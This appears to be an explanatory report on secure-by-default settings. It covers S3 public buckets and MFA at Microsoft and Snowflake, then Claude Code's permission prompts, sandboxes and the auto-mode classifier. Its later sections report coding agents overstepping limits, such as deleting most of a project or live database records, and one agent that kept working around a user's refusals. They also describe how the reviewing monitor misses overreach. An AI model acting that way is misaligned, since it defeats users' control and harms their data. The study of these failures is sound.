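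Giving only the right people access to a bucket was also hard. In *Stratosphere* (2021), Cable, Gregory and colleagues counted over 100 separate permissions in AWS's scheme, against 14 in Google's, and blamed this complexity for AWS's worse record. *State of AWS Security* (2022), by Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, suggests that teams write looser policies after "one too many" access-denied errors. Simplicity doesn't seem to be enough on its own, though. The Chinese company Alibaba offered only three settings, yet of the 123 public Alibaba buckets whose permissions Cable and colleagues could read, 70 used the most open one, which let strangers add or delete files. That is a very small sample.

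Cable and colleagues guessed bucket names, using methods borrowed from password cracking, and gathered others from internet records. They found 2.1 million buckets at the three companies, and anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them. Judging only by file names, they estimated that 10.6% of the public buckets held sensitive material, including 14,400 private cryptographic keys and 683,000 database dumps. One bucket held more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports. The researchers also set up 35 open buckets at each company. Strangers probed them within a day. AWS took four months to send a warning.

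Before AWS changed the default, it tried to help customers notice their mistakes. In November 2017 it added permission checks and a banner identifying public buckets, but according to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, "none of this seemed to work". Cable and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable AWS buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS launched a tool for finding exposed data and published several articles on the subject. The share was rising again within a year.

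In late 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a switch that overrides any policy or access list that would make a bucket public. AWS said the goal was to make clear that public access was for web hosting. The switch was on by default for buckets that people created on AWS's website, but off for buckets created by scripts and other software. Many companies set up their systems with such software, so a company could create buckets for years without the safe default applying to them.

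AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced on 13 December that S3 would turn on Block Public Access and disable access control lists (ACLs) for all new buckets, however customers created them. The change began on 5 April 2023 and reached every region by the end of the month. Existing buckets stayed as they were. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, a customer who tries to attach a public policy to a new bucket gets an access-denied error. The customer can still make the bucket public by first removing the block, which requires a specific permission.

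Amazon S3's new default security settings in April 2023 would break scripts that created public buckets in one step, so AWS told customers to review theirs. A user passed the warning to the makers of rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, in a thread titled *April 2023 Amazon S3 will change the default security configuration*. The change meant real work for a minority of customers, but AWS believed that most applications needed neither public buckets nor access control lists (ACLs).

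The results so far are modest. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of storage buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%. Most of the newly covered buckets would presumably have been private anyway. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), also from Datadog, reported that adoption of the blocks was levelling off and that leaks of medical and financial records continued.

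Old buckets explain part of this. Suppose that 2% of existing buckets are public and that a new default cuts the share among new buckets to 0.5%. If new buckets make up a fifth of the total, the overall share falls only to 1.7%, even though the default has prevented three-quarters of the exposure among new buckets. Some buckets are also public on purpose, and a default shouldn't be expected to change those. The public share of containers on Microsoft's rival storage service fell more, from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Microsoft began blocking public access for new storage accounts after November 2023. Its share started higher, so there may have been more accidental exposure to remove.

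### Microsoft's security defaults for company accounts

For years, Microsoft offered MFA but left each organisation to decide whether to use it, and few did. Miller (2025), an analyst who follows the company, recalls that less than 2% of active users had it when Microsoft first made it available to all its office customers. An administrator had to know it existed, choose the rules and get every member of staff to register a phone or an app. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that many customers had no security experts and often no IT staff; such firms were not considering MFA and deciding against it.

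Weinert reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA. If only 2% of accounts have MFA, 98% of hacked accounts would lack it even if it did nothing, but the figure still implies that accounts with MFA were hacked at most a twentieth as often as the others. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer and Burt, 2023), a study by Microsoft staff, examined business accounts with suspicious activity and found that over 99.99% of those with MFA stayed secure during the investigation.

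In October 2019 Microsoft began giving new customers a package called security defaults. It requires administrators to use MFA every time they sign in, and other users to do so when the location, device or task looks risky. It also turns off older login methods that can't support MFA. The package costs nothing extra and has almost no settings. Customers who want finer rules have to turn it off and write their own with a feature called Conditional Access.

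By May 2022 the package covered more than 30 million organisations, and Weinert reported that they suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The comparison is crude because the protected organisations were mostly newer, and may have been smaller and less attractive to attackers. But the overall figure includes the protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller than it would against unprotected customers alone.

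Unlike AWS and MongoDB, Microsoft then changed the setting for existing customers. The rollout began in June 2022 and was to cover 60 million more accounts. Administrators saw a notice when they signed in and could accept, opt out or postpone the decision for up to 14 days. If they did nothing, they now got the safe setting. Once the package was on, staff had another 14 days to register for MFA. Practical 365's *Need for Protection (and Good Security Defaults) Evident in the Cloud* (2022), an independent commentary, called the extension an excellent idea.

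Microsoft has since said that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free plans and that 94% keep them. The figure comes from a marketing page, but even if it is somewhat generous, it suggests that most of these customers had weaker logins because they had never chosen a setting. It also implies that about 1.2 million customers turned the defaults off, some perhaps to write stricter rules of their own.

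Microsoft's customers mostly kept a safe default, while many of MongoDB's removed theirs. One likely reason is that MFA only delays a user by a few seconds, whereas a database that refuses outside connections stops an application from running. Microsoft also started with organisations that had never touched their security settings and weren't using old software that the change would break. MongoDB's head of security told TechTarget that the company likewise checks whether anyone still uses an outdated version of encryption before turning it off. This caution keeps complaints down, but it also means that we can learn little from the 94% figure about customers with complicated systems.

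### Snowflake's delayed deadlines

Snowflake made multi-factor authentication (MFA) optional, so customers could sign in with only a password. In 2024 attackers logged in to accounts without MFA, using passwords that malware had stolen from customers' staff and contractors. They didn't break into Snowflake's own systems. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, reported that about 165 organisations might have been exposed.

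That October, Snowflake made MFA the default for new accounts. It then set out a plan for everyone else, summarised by Cybersecurity Dive. In April 2025, people in accounts without custom login rules would have to enrol in MFA. In August the requirement would override custom rules, and by November no one would be able to sign in with a password alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Snowflake Pledges to Make MFA Mandatory* connects the plan to a public security pledge Snowflake had signed with CISA. The final stage went further than a safe default because customers would not be able to turn it off.

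The plan slipped several times. Snowflake withdrew one of the 2025 steps from a software release, as Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)* records, and later replaced it with a step in another release. A May 2025 announcement by Snowflake (2025) exempted outside reporting tools such as Microsoft's Power BI until March 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* then gave a new timetable:

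- Between September 2025 and January 2026, everyone who signs in to Snowflake's own website with a password needs MFA.
- Between May and July 2026, newly created users need it everywhere, including in reporting tools.
- Between August and October 2026, the rule extends to all existing users.

Snowflake had planned to finish in August 2026, but says it added two months after customers complained that the milestones were too complex. Trial accounts and accounts that exist only to read shared data are exempt.

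Programs that log in to Snowflake cause most of the difficulty. A person can confirm a login on a phone, but a program that copies sales figures into Snowflake every night can't. Its owner has to replace the password with another method, such as a cryptographic key, and repeat this for every such program, including any that a former colleague set up and nobody remembers. Makers of products that connect to Snowflake had to warn their customers. Bauernfeind, writing for the data company Qlik, told administrators that the change would affect their connections unless they prepared for it, and recommended switching to keys. *Snowflake's mandatory MFA* (Supermetrics, 2025) also told customers that they had to act.

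A preset can't remove this configuration work, because Snowflake doesn't know what each customer has connected. The company did spread the work over two years and supply better tools. Its announcements give deadlines and methods but don't report how many accounts attackers have broken into since, so the case is better evidence of the work involved in closing a default than of the benefit.

The four vendors' announcements don't mention customers leaving because of a closed default, though they probably wouldn't mention it if it had happened. To satisfy customers, Snowflake delayed a measure it considered necessary, which is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. Those customers had a lot of bargaining power, and their data would have been slow and expensive to move elsewhere. A younger product with easily replaced customers might find such a change harder to impose, or might never have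 as many old connections to break.

### What else changed at the same time

Open MongoDB databases fell by about nine-tenths between the 2015 and 2026 counts. The new default surely helped, but no one can tell from the counts how much, because other things changed during those years. MongoDB also rewrote its documentation, put a warning on its download page and started selling a hosted version with security switched on. Attackers wiped tens of thousands of open databases, which must have made many owners more careful and taken some servers off the internet for good. Servers running the oldest versions also wore out or were replaced.

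The same goes for S3. Datadog attributes the spread of public access blocks to growing awareness as well as the new default. Its figures come from its own customers, who pay for monitoring and are probably more careful than most, and its sample grew from about 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands in 2024. Cable and colleagues note that cloud storage also became easier to start using, which worked in the opposite direction. If a service attracts less experienced customers every year, exposure can rise even while its settings improve.

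Comparing new and old installations at the same moment avoids some of these problems, because both are exposed to the same news and attackers. Datadog made such a comparison for another AWS protection. Programs on a rented AWS server can request temporary credentials from a built-in service, and the first version of that service has a weakness that lets an attacker trick a program into handing them over. AWS released a safer version in 2019 but kept the old one available unless the customer turned it off. In 2022, 93% of servers still allowed the old version. AWS then required the safer version by default in one of its popular operating systems, and in March 2024 it let customers set the same default for all new servers in a region. In September 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks blocked the old version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

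Teams that launch servers often may be more up to date in other ways, so some of that gap would exist without any change of default. In the same data, about 70% of servers had used only the safer version for the previous two weeks, and their owners could apparently have shut off the old one without breaking anything. Only 32% of servers had it shut off. Work that depended on the old version can't explain the difference. The owners may never have heard of the setting, or they may have been unwilling to search through logs to find out whether closing it was safe, which takes effort even when the answer is yes.

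Vendors still ship new products with permissive defaults. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud creates AI services with long-lived access keys, and that 97% of the organisations using these services keep that default. On Amazon's equivalent service, 17% of organisations use such keys. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the Microsoft figure includes organisations that have the keys available but may not use them.

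## Claude Code users and permission prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer starts it in a project's folder and describes a task, and it reads code, edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine. It shipped with a cautious default, unlike MongoDB, which originally shipped with an open one that many customers never changed. Most people who ran Claude Code with few limits before August 2026 had therefore loosened it themselves. They were often risking their own files, so they had more reason to be careful than a shop whose customers bear most of the loss.

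### The original permission design

Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide from April 2025, described the company's approach as deliberately conservative. The agent could read files freely, but it needed the user's approval for anything that might change the system, including file edits and many shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do nearly anything the user can, from running a test to erasing a folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that prompts seemed a reasonable safeguard because the typical user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risk. However, users began to show approval fatigue within weeks.

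A user had four main ways to deal with the prompts:

- Approve the action once. The same command brings up another prompt next time.
- Choose "don't ask again" or write an allow rule, which is a standing rule that lets a type of action run without a prompt. For shell commands the permission is permanent within that project. For file edits it ends with the session.
- Use a sandbox, which Anthropic had added by October 2025, partly because of approval fatigue. Commands inside it need fewer prompts because their reach is limited.
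- Enter bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts, by starting the program with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The 2025 guide recommended doing this only in a container (an isolated environment) with no internet access, and warned of data loss and theft.

Users could also write rules that block an action or always require a permission prompt, and these override allow rules. Claude Code enforces all of these rules outside the model.

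Permission prompts remained the default until August 2026, when Anthropic switched new sessions to automatic review, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user.

### One developer's session

Suppose a developer at the shoe shop asks Claude Code to find out why refunds on gift-card orders are off by a few cents. The shop's refund code is in Python. The prompts in this invented session follow the rules in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* as of May 2026.

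| The agent's next step | Prompt? | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for "gift card" and read four files | No | |
| Edit `refunds.py` | Yes | Allow edits until the session ends |
| Run the tests with `python -m pytest` | Yes | Yes, once |
| Run a two-line Python script that prints one order | Yes | Yes, once |
| Run the same script for a different order | Yes | Yes, once |
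| Write `check_refunds.py`, which recalculates last month's refunds | No | |
| Run `python check_refunds.py` | Yes | Yes, once |
| Run the tests again | Yes | Yes, once |

She has now answered six prompts, five of them for harmless Python commands, and she still has the bug. A permanent rule for the test command would have saved her one prompt, but it wouldn't have covered the short scripts, because the text of the command changes each time. Narrow rules often fail when the wording of a command varies. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub won't match if the command puts an option before the address or uses `https` instead of `http`.

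So she opens her settings and adds one line to the list of allowed actions:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(python:*)"]
  }
}
```

In the rule `Bash(python:*)`, `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and `:*` matches whatever comes next. The rule therefore approves every command that begins with `python`, and the user no longer sees permission prompts for those commands.

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, so the rule also approves this command, which deletes a folder of photographs:

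```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/sam/photos')"
```

Python code can also upload a file or start another program, including one for which she has no allow rule. Her rules against particular actions don't fully protect her either. If she has forbidden Claude Code to read the file containing the shop's passwords, that rule covers its built-in file tools and familiar commands for displaying files, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. The rule allowing Python is too broad in the same way as a Content Security Policy that trusts a whole host.

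The rule also stays in effect after the bug is fixed. Anthropic explains that a permanent approval for a shell command is saved in a settings file and applies to later sessions in the same project. If the command combines several steps, one approval can save up to five rules. Teams can also share a settings file along with their code, which would give her colleagues the Python rule without their having seen the prompts that led to it.

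Even a narrow approval can cover more than it seems to. If she permanently approves `python check_refunds.py` and has allowed edits, the agent can rewrite that file and run the new version without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. To judge such a request properly, she would have to read the script. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day because of the prompts. At 30 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 50 minutes, even if she didn't open any scripts.

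### Anthropic's usage figures

Anthropic published an approval rate in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It published a newer rate, along with data on users' settings, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026).

| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | 97% |
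| Proposed plans that users rejected | August 2026 | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a shell allow rule | June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Had a rule allowing any shell command | June 2026 | 5% |
| Had a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*` | June 2026 | 43% |
| Users who had tried bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | June 2026 | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | June 2026 | 25% |

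The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users had a broad rule, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had a broad one. Broad rules are common either way, but whether people who write rules usually try to keep them narrow depends heavily on which reading is right.

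The 62% figure covers very different behaviour. Someone who once chose "don't ask again" for a test command counts the same as someone who uses bypass mode every day. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. If one user in ten always chose bypass mode and opened three times as many sessions as each of the others, a quarter of all sessions would start in bypass mode.

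Some outside evidence suggests that broad permissions are common. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub and found that developers had given the agent extensive rights to download web content and to change or delete files without asking. UpGuard reported in a February summary that one in five developers allowed high-risk actions with no human oversight. But each file records one person's local permissions, people who publish these files may be less careful than most, and UpGuard sells protection against this kind of risk.

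### What a high approval rate can mean

An approval rate of 97% is compatible with careful review. If 30 of a developer's 1,000 prompts deserve a refusal and she judges every prompt correctly, she approves 97%. A colleague who refuses 30 of the same prompts at random also approves 97%, while letting through nearly all the bad requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

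Anthropic supports this interpretation by pointing out that the same users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they don't simply accept whatever the agent proposes. But developers can find much more to disagree with in a plan than in a command to run the tests, because a plan may add a feature nobody wanted or change the wrong part of the program. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, as the menu option reads "No, keep planning". So users could read plans and commands equally closely and still reject plans far more often.

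The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is slightly more worrying. As users write rules for routine commands, those commands stop producing prompts, so the remaining requests should be more questionable on average. Careful users would then refuse a larger share of them, but the share refused fell. Fatigue would explain this, but so would better models that propose fewer bad commands, or a change in who uses the product, and Anthropic doesn't separate them. A more direct test is to place a dangerous command among routine ones. Anthropic did this while testing automatic review, and most participants approved the command.

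Public reports show that poor review by users can contribute to real harm. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or having flaws that could let this happen. Of these, 97 concerned Claude Code. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the permission prompt had not made the command's effect clear; a few reports fell into both groups. Weaknesses in the software's safeguards contributed more often, in 218 reports.

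We can't tell from these counts how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, but if people did about 28% of their work that way, we would expect about that share even if it added no risk. The share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June 2026 was not far below 28%, although that figure covers only one product and a later date. People are also more likely to post about a wiped disk than about an agent that created an unwanted file.

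### How practitioners handle the prompts

In a study from October 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked people what they were thinking when they approved a command, which usage data can't show. Of the 18 people they interviewed, 12 used Claude Code. Their survey covered coding agents in general and didn't record which one each person used, so its percentages can't be matched to Anthropic's.

Among those who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. People probably overstate how carefully they read, and the researchers think the share who admitted becoming less careful over time, 33.6%, is likely an underestimate.

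Many practitioners check requests more closely when they look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they did so when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. Some looked at only part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it named and 25.2% looking mainly at the command or title. This is a sensible way to handle many prompts if the risky ones stand out, but a request to run `python check_refunds.py` looks the same whether the script adds up refunds or deletes them. Someone watching for deletions can therefore miss one made through an interpreter command.

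People who approve prompts quickly may still supervise the agent in other ways. When asked how they oversee its work, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect it, 52.3% check the result at the end and 50.5% set constraints beforehand, but 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. A developer who approves every edit may still read all the changes before using them. This works well for code, because developers can usually restore an earlier version, but a later review can't undo the harm if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

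Refusing a request can be frustrating as well. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. A refusal blocks one action, but the user may have meant to rule out every other way of getting the same result.

### Reasons for broad rules and bypass mode

An inherited default fits these cases worst of the five explanations for a permissive setup. The original default was restrictive, and Anthropic counted allow rules that users had created by hand. Some developers may have inherited broad rules from a team's shared settings, but somebody on the team had to write them.

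The work of configuration best explains the broad allow rules. The developer at the shoe shop needed many slightly different commands, and a narrow rule would have prevented few of the prompts. Anthropic says that many users set up interpreter rules for convenience. The interviews also support this explanation. One person told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another did read each one and called it exhausting. A third often approved requests without much thought because they were in a hurry to deliver something.

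Zhong and colleagues describe a case similar to that of the administrators who opened a file to everyone after an access error. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear up some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user meant to allow one particular job, but the permission also covered every later deletion.

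Some users would enter bypass mode even if prompts were easy to answer, because it lets the agent work unattended and the default setting does not. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison says that Claude Code in this mode feels like "a completely different product", because he can leave it to solve a hard problem while he does something else. If an agent stops for approval five minutes after its user has gone to lunch, one prompt wastes an hour. Making that prompt shorter or clearer wouldn't help, because nobody is there to read it. In the same talk in which he praises bypass mode, Willison also tells people never to use it.

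Most people who use bypass mode probably know it is risky. The option has the word "dangerously" in its name, and according to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code show a warning before the first interactive session and require the user to accept responsibility. Later sessions skip the warning, so it may have little effect on someone who has used the mode for months.

People could more easily misunderstand `python:*`, which looks like permission to use one familiar program but lets the agent run code that can open any file the developer's account can read. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data. The survey and Anthropic's data cover different people, but broad rules are so common that some developers have probably allowed what they say they never would. One interviewee became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents,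 as you would expect of someone who had underestimated the risk.

Other developers may have judged the risk correctly and found it small. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox or similar controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permissions there. Some were also less strict on personal projects than at work. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, so developers may be following that recommendation in an unknown share of the 25% of sessions. Skipping the prompts does little harm in a container with no internet access and nothing valuable inside, but the same setting is permissive on a laptop that holds customer records. Anthropic's figure combines the two cases.

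Growing trust probably contributes as well, and Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new ones. But users can also approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. The "don't ask again" option makes this mistake easy because a tired user can choose it at any prompt, and for a shell command that one answer becomes a permanent rule.

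## Sandboxes and automatic review in coding agents

By early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both knew that many users were avoiding permission prompts by allowing whole categories of commands or turning the prompts off. Each company now offers a sandbox and automatic review, which take over some of the work its users were avoiding. By default, OpenAI's Codex relies on the sandbox and Claude Code relies on automatic review.

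### File and network boundaries

A coding agent's sandbox limits which folders the agent's commands can change, which network addresses they can contact and, in some setups, which files they can read. The file and network limits work best together, since a script that reads a customer list can't leak it without a connection.

The operating system enforces these limits, using the built-in Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits apply to every program the agent starts as well as to its own file edits. This avoids the main weakness of a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`. If a Python script tries to delete a folder of photographs outside the project, the operating system blocks it, however harmless the command looked. The user doesn't have to read the script or predict how the agent will word the command.

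By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project's folder, but it has no network access. It asks the user before changing a file elsewhere or running a command that needs the internet. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes other default protections. Codex can't alter the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. If a project has no version history, Codex recommends a read-only mode. Its web search uses a stored index of pages, which makes it less likely to read fresh malicious instructions. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, it can use the network to install software but then goes offline, and the system removes passwords and keys before the agent starts work.

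Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the research on defaults suggests that many users will never turn it on. In March 2026 Anthropic described it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The sandbox removed at most 93% of the prompts, because many of the 9,280 actions were probably harmless steps, such as reading a file, that wouldn't have caused a prompt even without a sandbox. Answering the remaining 720 prompts at 30 seconds each would still take six hours.

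### When a task needs the network

Suppose the shoe shop's developer repeats her refund investigation in Codex. She can let it edit `refunds.py` and run the tests without a single prompt. But the short script that prints an order has to fetch it from the shop's order system, which runs on another server. Codex stops and asks her. If she doesn't want to approve every lookup, she can add this to her settings:

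```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true
```

The script now works, but every command the agent runs can reach the whole internet. To allow only the order system, she also has to turn on a filter and list the address:

```toml
[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "orders.shoeshop.example" = "allow" }
```

The filter has an effect only if she has also turned on network access, and network access without the filter is unrestricted. The shorter configuration is therefore the more permissive one, though it is still much safer than bypass mode because it keeps the limits on changing files.

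With the filter, she also has to deal with other details that she could ignore under the default. A rule for `*.example.com` covers the addresses under that name but not `example.com` itself, which needs a different pattern. The filter also blocks connections to programs on her own machine, so she needs an exception if she keeps a test database there. These precautions are sensible, but each gives her another blocked action to diagnose.

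Companies can do this work once and share the result. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules for a kind of task. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its own staff, and its *Running Codex safely* lists centrally managed settings, network policies and logs among the controls. A large company can give the job to a security team, but at the shoe shop it would probably fall to the developer who wants to get on with the refunds.

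A local sandbox also offers little protection when the agent uses an outside service. If she connects Codex to the payment company through MCP, refunds happen on that company's computers, which her sandbox doesn't control. Codex therefore goes back to asking for approval. It always asks before a call that the tool's description marks as destructive, so the protection depends partly on whether the tool's maker labelled it correctly.

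Some programs won't run in a sandbox unless the user weakens it. In October 2026 Claude Code gained a setting that lets sandboxed commands on Linux run software such as the Chromium browser, but Anthropic warns that it also lets commands get around the sandbox's file protections. Codex's own sandbox may fail to start inside a container, in which case OpenAI advises users to secure the container and run Codex with full access inside it. That is reasonable if someone has actually secured the container.

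Users of Claude Code can avoid some of this work by combining the sandbox with automatic review. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, and the reviewing model judges the list along with the command. Approved addresses open for that command only, and the user doesn't have to write a rule.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced automatic review in March 2026 under the name auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer choice for people who would otherwise run long tasks in bypass mode. Anthropic calls the reviewing model the classifier.

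Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. With a few exceptions, a matching rule settles whether the action runs, fails or goes to the user.
2. It allows actions that only read and edits to files in the project, apart from certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

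The classifier described in March works in two passes. A quick pass answers yes or no, and a slower pass reasons about anything the quick one flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, so malicious text in them can't influence it directly.

If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the code as well as the command, so it can catch a deletion inside `check_refunds.py` that a developer would miss if she read only the prompt. It is less able to catch a deletion in a script that was already in the project, because it may receive only the command that runs the script.

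Anthropic first shipped more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using credentials or code the agent had no reason to trust, and bypassing other people's review. Its November 2026 documentation lists more than forty. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion of cloud files, releases to a live product, and attempts to disable a security test. It treats the project's folder, and any online copies of the project already connected when the session began, as trusted.

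Anthropic has also removed at least one restriction. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quoted a March rule that blocked uploading changes directly to a project's main branch because doing so bypasses colleagues' review. The November list allows it, although a project can still protect its own main branch. Many small teams work on the main branch every day, so the old rule probably blocked a lot of legitimate work. If so, Anthropic loosened it for much the same reason that deployers loosen their own limits.

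A user can clear some blocks by telling Claude that an action is allowed, but the permission has to be specific. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let Claude overwrite a shared copy of the code, because it doesn't name the branch. An instruction such as "don't push" works as a temporary block, but Claude Code can lose it when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

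When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as rules for every shell command or every Python command. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still work. The developer's `Bash(python:*)` rule stays in her settings file and takes effect again if she leaves auto mode. Suspending these rules avoids the problem of leftover settings, which may have weakened MongoDB's safe default. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will never be complete.

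If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier doesn't know enough about the user's systems, and the remedy is to list the storage, services and code repositories it should trust. This is configuration work too, but less than writing a rule for every command. In October Anthropic added a guided setup that studies the project and recent sessions to gather this information.

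### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

The March article reported how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones that the user hadn't authorised. The harmless actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, and the dangerous ones were real attempts by the agent.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
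|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Anthropic accepted the added risk in order to interrupt users less. The two-pass design may still be safer overall, because many users would go back to bypass mode if the classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

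The 17% rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

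By August Anthropic had compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

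Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so combining their refusals with auto mode's blocks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but it can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have read or understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

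The study probably makes people look more careless than they are at work. The testers had no files of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that a research company wouldn't let them do any harm. Most of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something. But that extra care would not easily close the gap, because even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects than the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

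Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which depends heavily on which commands were chosen. A classifier with a long list of known dangers is well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. The March cases were harder because the danger depended on what the user had asked for, and the classifier caught 83% of those. The August comparison doesn't measure wrongful blocks, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March is reassuring on this point, but it comes from an earlier version and Anthropic's own staff, whose work may not be typical.

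Auto mode also lets an agent work longer without supervision, which gives it more chances to do harm. In the study, 116 dangerous commands got past the classifier and 910 got past the testers. If those rates held in ordinary use, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before its user was worse off.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. The agent did serious unrequested harm, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

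These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety system flags. Suppose that in each mode, six of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm and the system flags all six. If it flags 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions in total but 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. To rule this out, we would need to know how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of them the system flagged.

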